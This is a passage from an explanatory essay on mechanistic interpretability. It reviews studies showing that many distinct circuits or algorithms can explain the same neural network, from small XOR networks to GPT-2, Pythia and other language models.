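Two of the formulas that matched this network are also hard to tell apart. One requires "at least one" and "not both", and the other rules out "both" and "neither". Their steps are in the same two neurons, with the meanings of high and low swapped. Other conflicts are more substantial. For example, some explanations disagree about which of two neurons holds the step "at least one". The totals therefore overstate the number of distinct explanations, but the tests still left more than one.

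### Do larger networks have the same problem?

A network with six hidden neurons and four possible inputs is so small that many explanations could fit it by coincidence. Méloux and colleagues agree that their networks are very different from language models, but they found more explanations in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but those layers were as small as the XOR network, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

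Language models now provide evidence too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify indirect objects, the task for which Wang and colleagues had found a circuit of 26 heads. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each picks the right name 100% of the time when everything else in the model is set to zero. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three connections, and they could remove any of them and still find another good circuit.

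Chen and colleagues conclude that a task can have several mechanisms that coexist in normal operation, which goes further than their results require. When they removed the first circuit and left everything else in place, accuracy fell to 46%, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. We would expect a fully independent second circuit to keep working. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit. Drori's nonsense task is another reason for caution, since the pruning there also set everything else to zero. Chen's experiment does show that more than one circuit can work perfectly in isolation, even in a real language model.

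*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used questions that take two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step only, while keeping the rest of the model running. This usually made "France" a more likely answer than "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

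| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

In 17 of 28 cases, two groups of neurons with no members in common could each change the answer. This was much more common when the model's initial confidence in its answer was low (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13). Yavuz considers this comparison exploratory because the cutoff for low confidence was based on some of the results. The pattern would make sense, though, since many different changes can alter a close decision. These groups may therefore reflect how easily the answer changes more than where the model computes it.

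### Stricter tests and a wider range of inputs

Another reply is that bad explanations survive because the tests are too easy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of this. Two parts of a system, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A always gives the right output, and so does a circuit containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't settle which is right. A harder test is to set B to 1 when the input is 0. The full system then outputs 1, but the circuit without B still outputs 0. If we also do this for A, only the circuit containing both parts matches the full system in both tests.

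The right intervention can therefore remove false candidates, as adversarial ablation did with the six-part explanation of "her". But Méloux and colleagues' algorithm-first search already required every tested intervention to have the right effect, and many explanations passed. The researchers suggest a stricter version of this requirement that would also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. Simplicity is a less promising criterion because it couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that if circuits don't have to be minimal, researchers can always create another by adding a variable that doesn't affect the output. But finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable, so they can't simply require it in practice.

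Harder training has mixed effects on the number of explanations that fit a network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to six logical functions at once, which should leave fewer spare neurons for each. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of functions rose to four, with no clear change after that. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of circuits from about 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The noise made no significant difference to the algorithm-first results.

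For brackets, testing on longer sequences is a good way to tell algorithms apart. Wen and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. The networks' accuracy was far from perfect on sequences of 400 to 500, so many of them hadn't learned a fully general method. Networks that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse, and penalizing violations in the training loss made the networks more accurate on long sequences. Even if a network scored perfectly at every length, we would still have to look inside it to find its attention pattern, because many patterns satisfy the balance condition exactly.

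Testing a wider range of inputs may also show that a network uses more than one mechanism for the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared the circuits that models use for different sentence templates of the same task and found little overlap, even in models with only 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. An explanation that is correct for one template could therefore be wrong for another.

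### Different descriptions of the same mechanism

Descriptions of a network that seem to conflict may all be true. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition and would judge each way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The bracket and modular addition networks support part of this view. The uniform-attention network both tracks the open brackets and attends equally to every token, and the account of modular addition based on remainders is compatible with the Pizza algorithm.

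The reply doesn't cover every disagreement. Clock and Pizza, for example, describe the same step but imply different measurements. If two descriptions imply different results for some measurement or intervention, at least one is wrong, whatever our purposes. We lose nothing by choosing the more convenient description when both always imply the same results, as with the swapped meanings of high and low in the XOR network.

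In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to language-model circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, as induction heads do. Using tokens of different rarity, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare and common tokens had noticeably different connections, so someone comparing diagrams might have concluded that the models copy rare words in a special way.

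But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between texts with rare and common tokens also gave no reliable sign of separate mechanisms. To check that their tests could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these, ablations had already shown that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

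The study's explanation is that a model often has several routes for the same information, but the search program keeps only some of them, and small differences in the data can change which ones. This suggests that some of the variety in published circuits comes from the search and not from the model. The study also shows that overly generous testing can inflate a circuit's apparent accuracy. The common practice of keeping all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The study can't rule out differences at a finer level, such as separate features within one attention head.

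### Is it enough to predict and control?

The last reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrange's way or Hamilton's. The two formulations involve different basic quantities but give the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is easier.

Explanations of neural networks are rarely guaranteed to hold beyond the cases tested, so two of them may give the same predictions on every test so far and different ones on the next. The school method of addition predicts all of Haiku's correct sums, but someone who wanted to change how the model carries the 1 would find no such step in the pathways that Lindsey and colleagues traced. The method would probably also fail to predict many of the model's mistakes.

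An intervention that controls a model's output can also mislead researchers about why it works. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers and looked for neurons that affected its choice. Setting 12 of them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The same 12 neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and for new capitals. They seem to supply a constant signal that the model needs in order to answer, rather than store or retrieve facts about particular capitals, as these results might suggest. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, and replacing them with activations from questions about other countries hardly changed the answers.

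A pragmatic standard therefore has to include the cases in which people will rely on the explanation. If rival explanations agree on those cases, it doesn't matter much which one we use. The circuits of Makou and colleagues seem to be interchangeable in this sense, at least for copying tokens. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested circuits that differed because of reasonable choices in the analysis, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Two careful researchers could therefore study the same behaviour in the same model and find circuits that behave differently.
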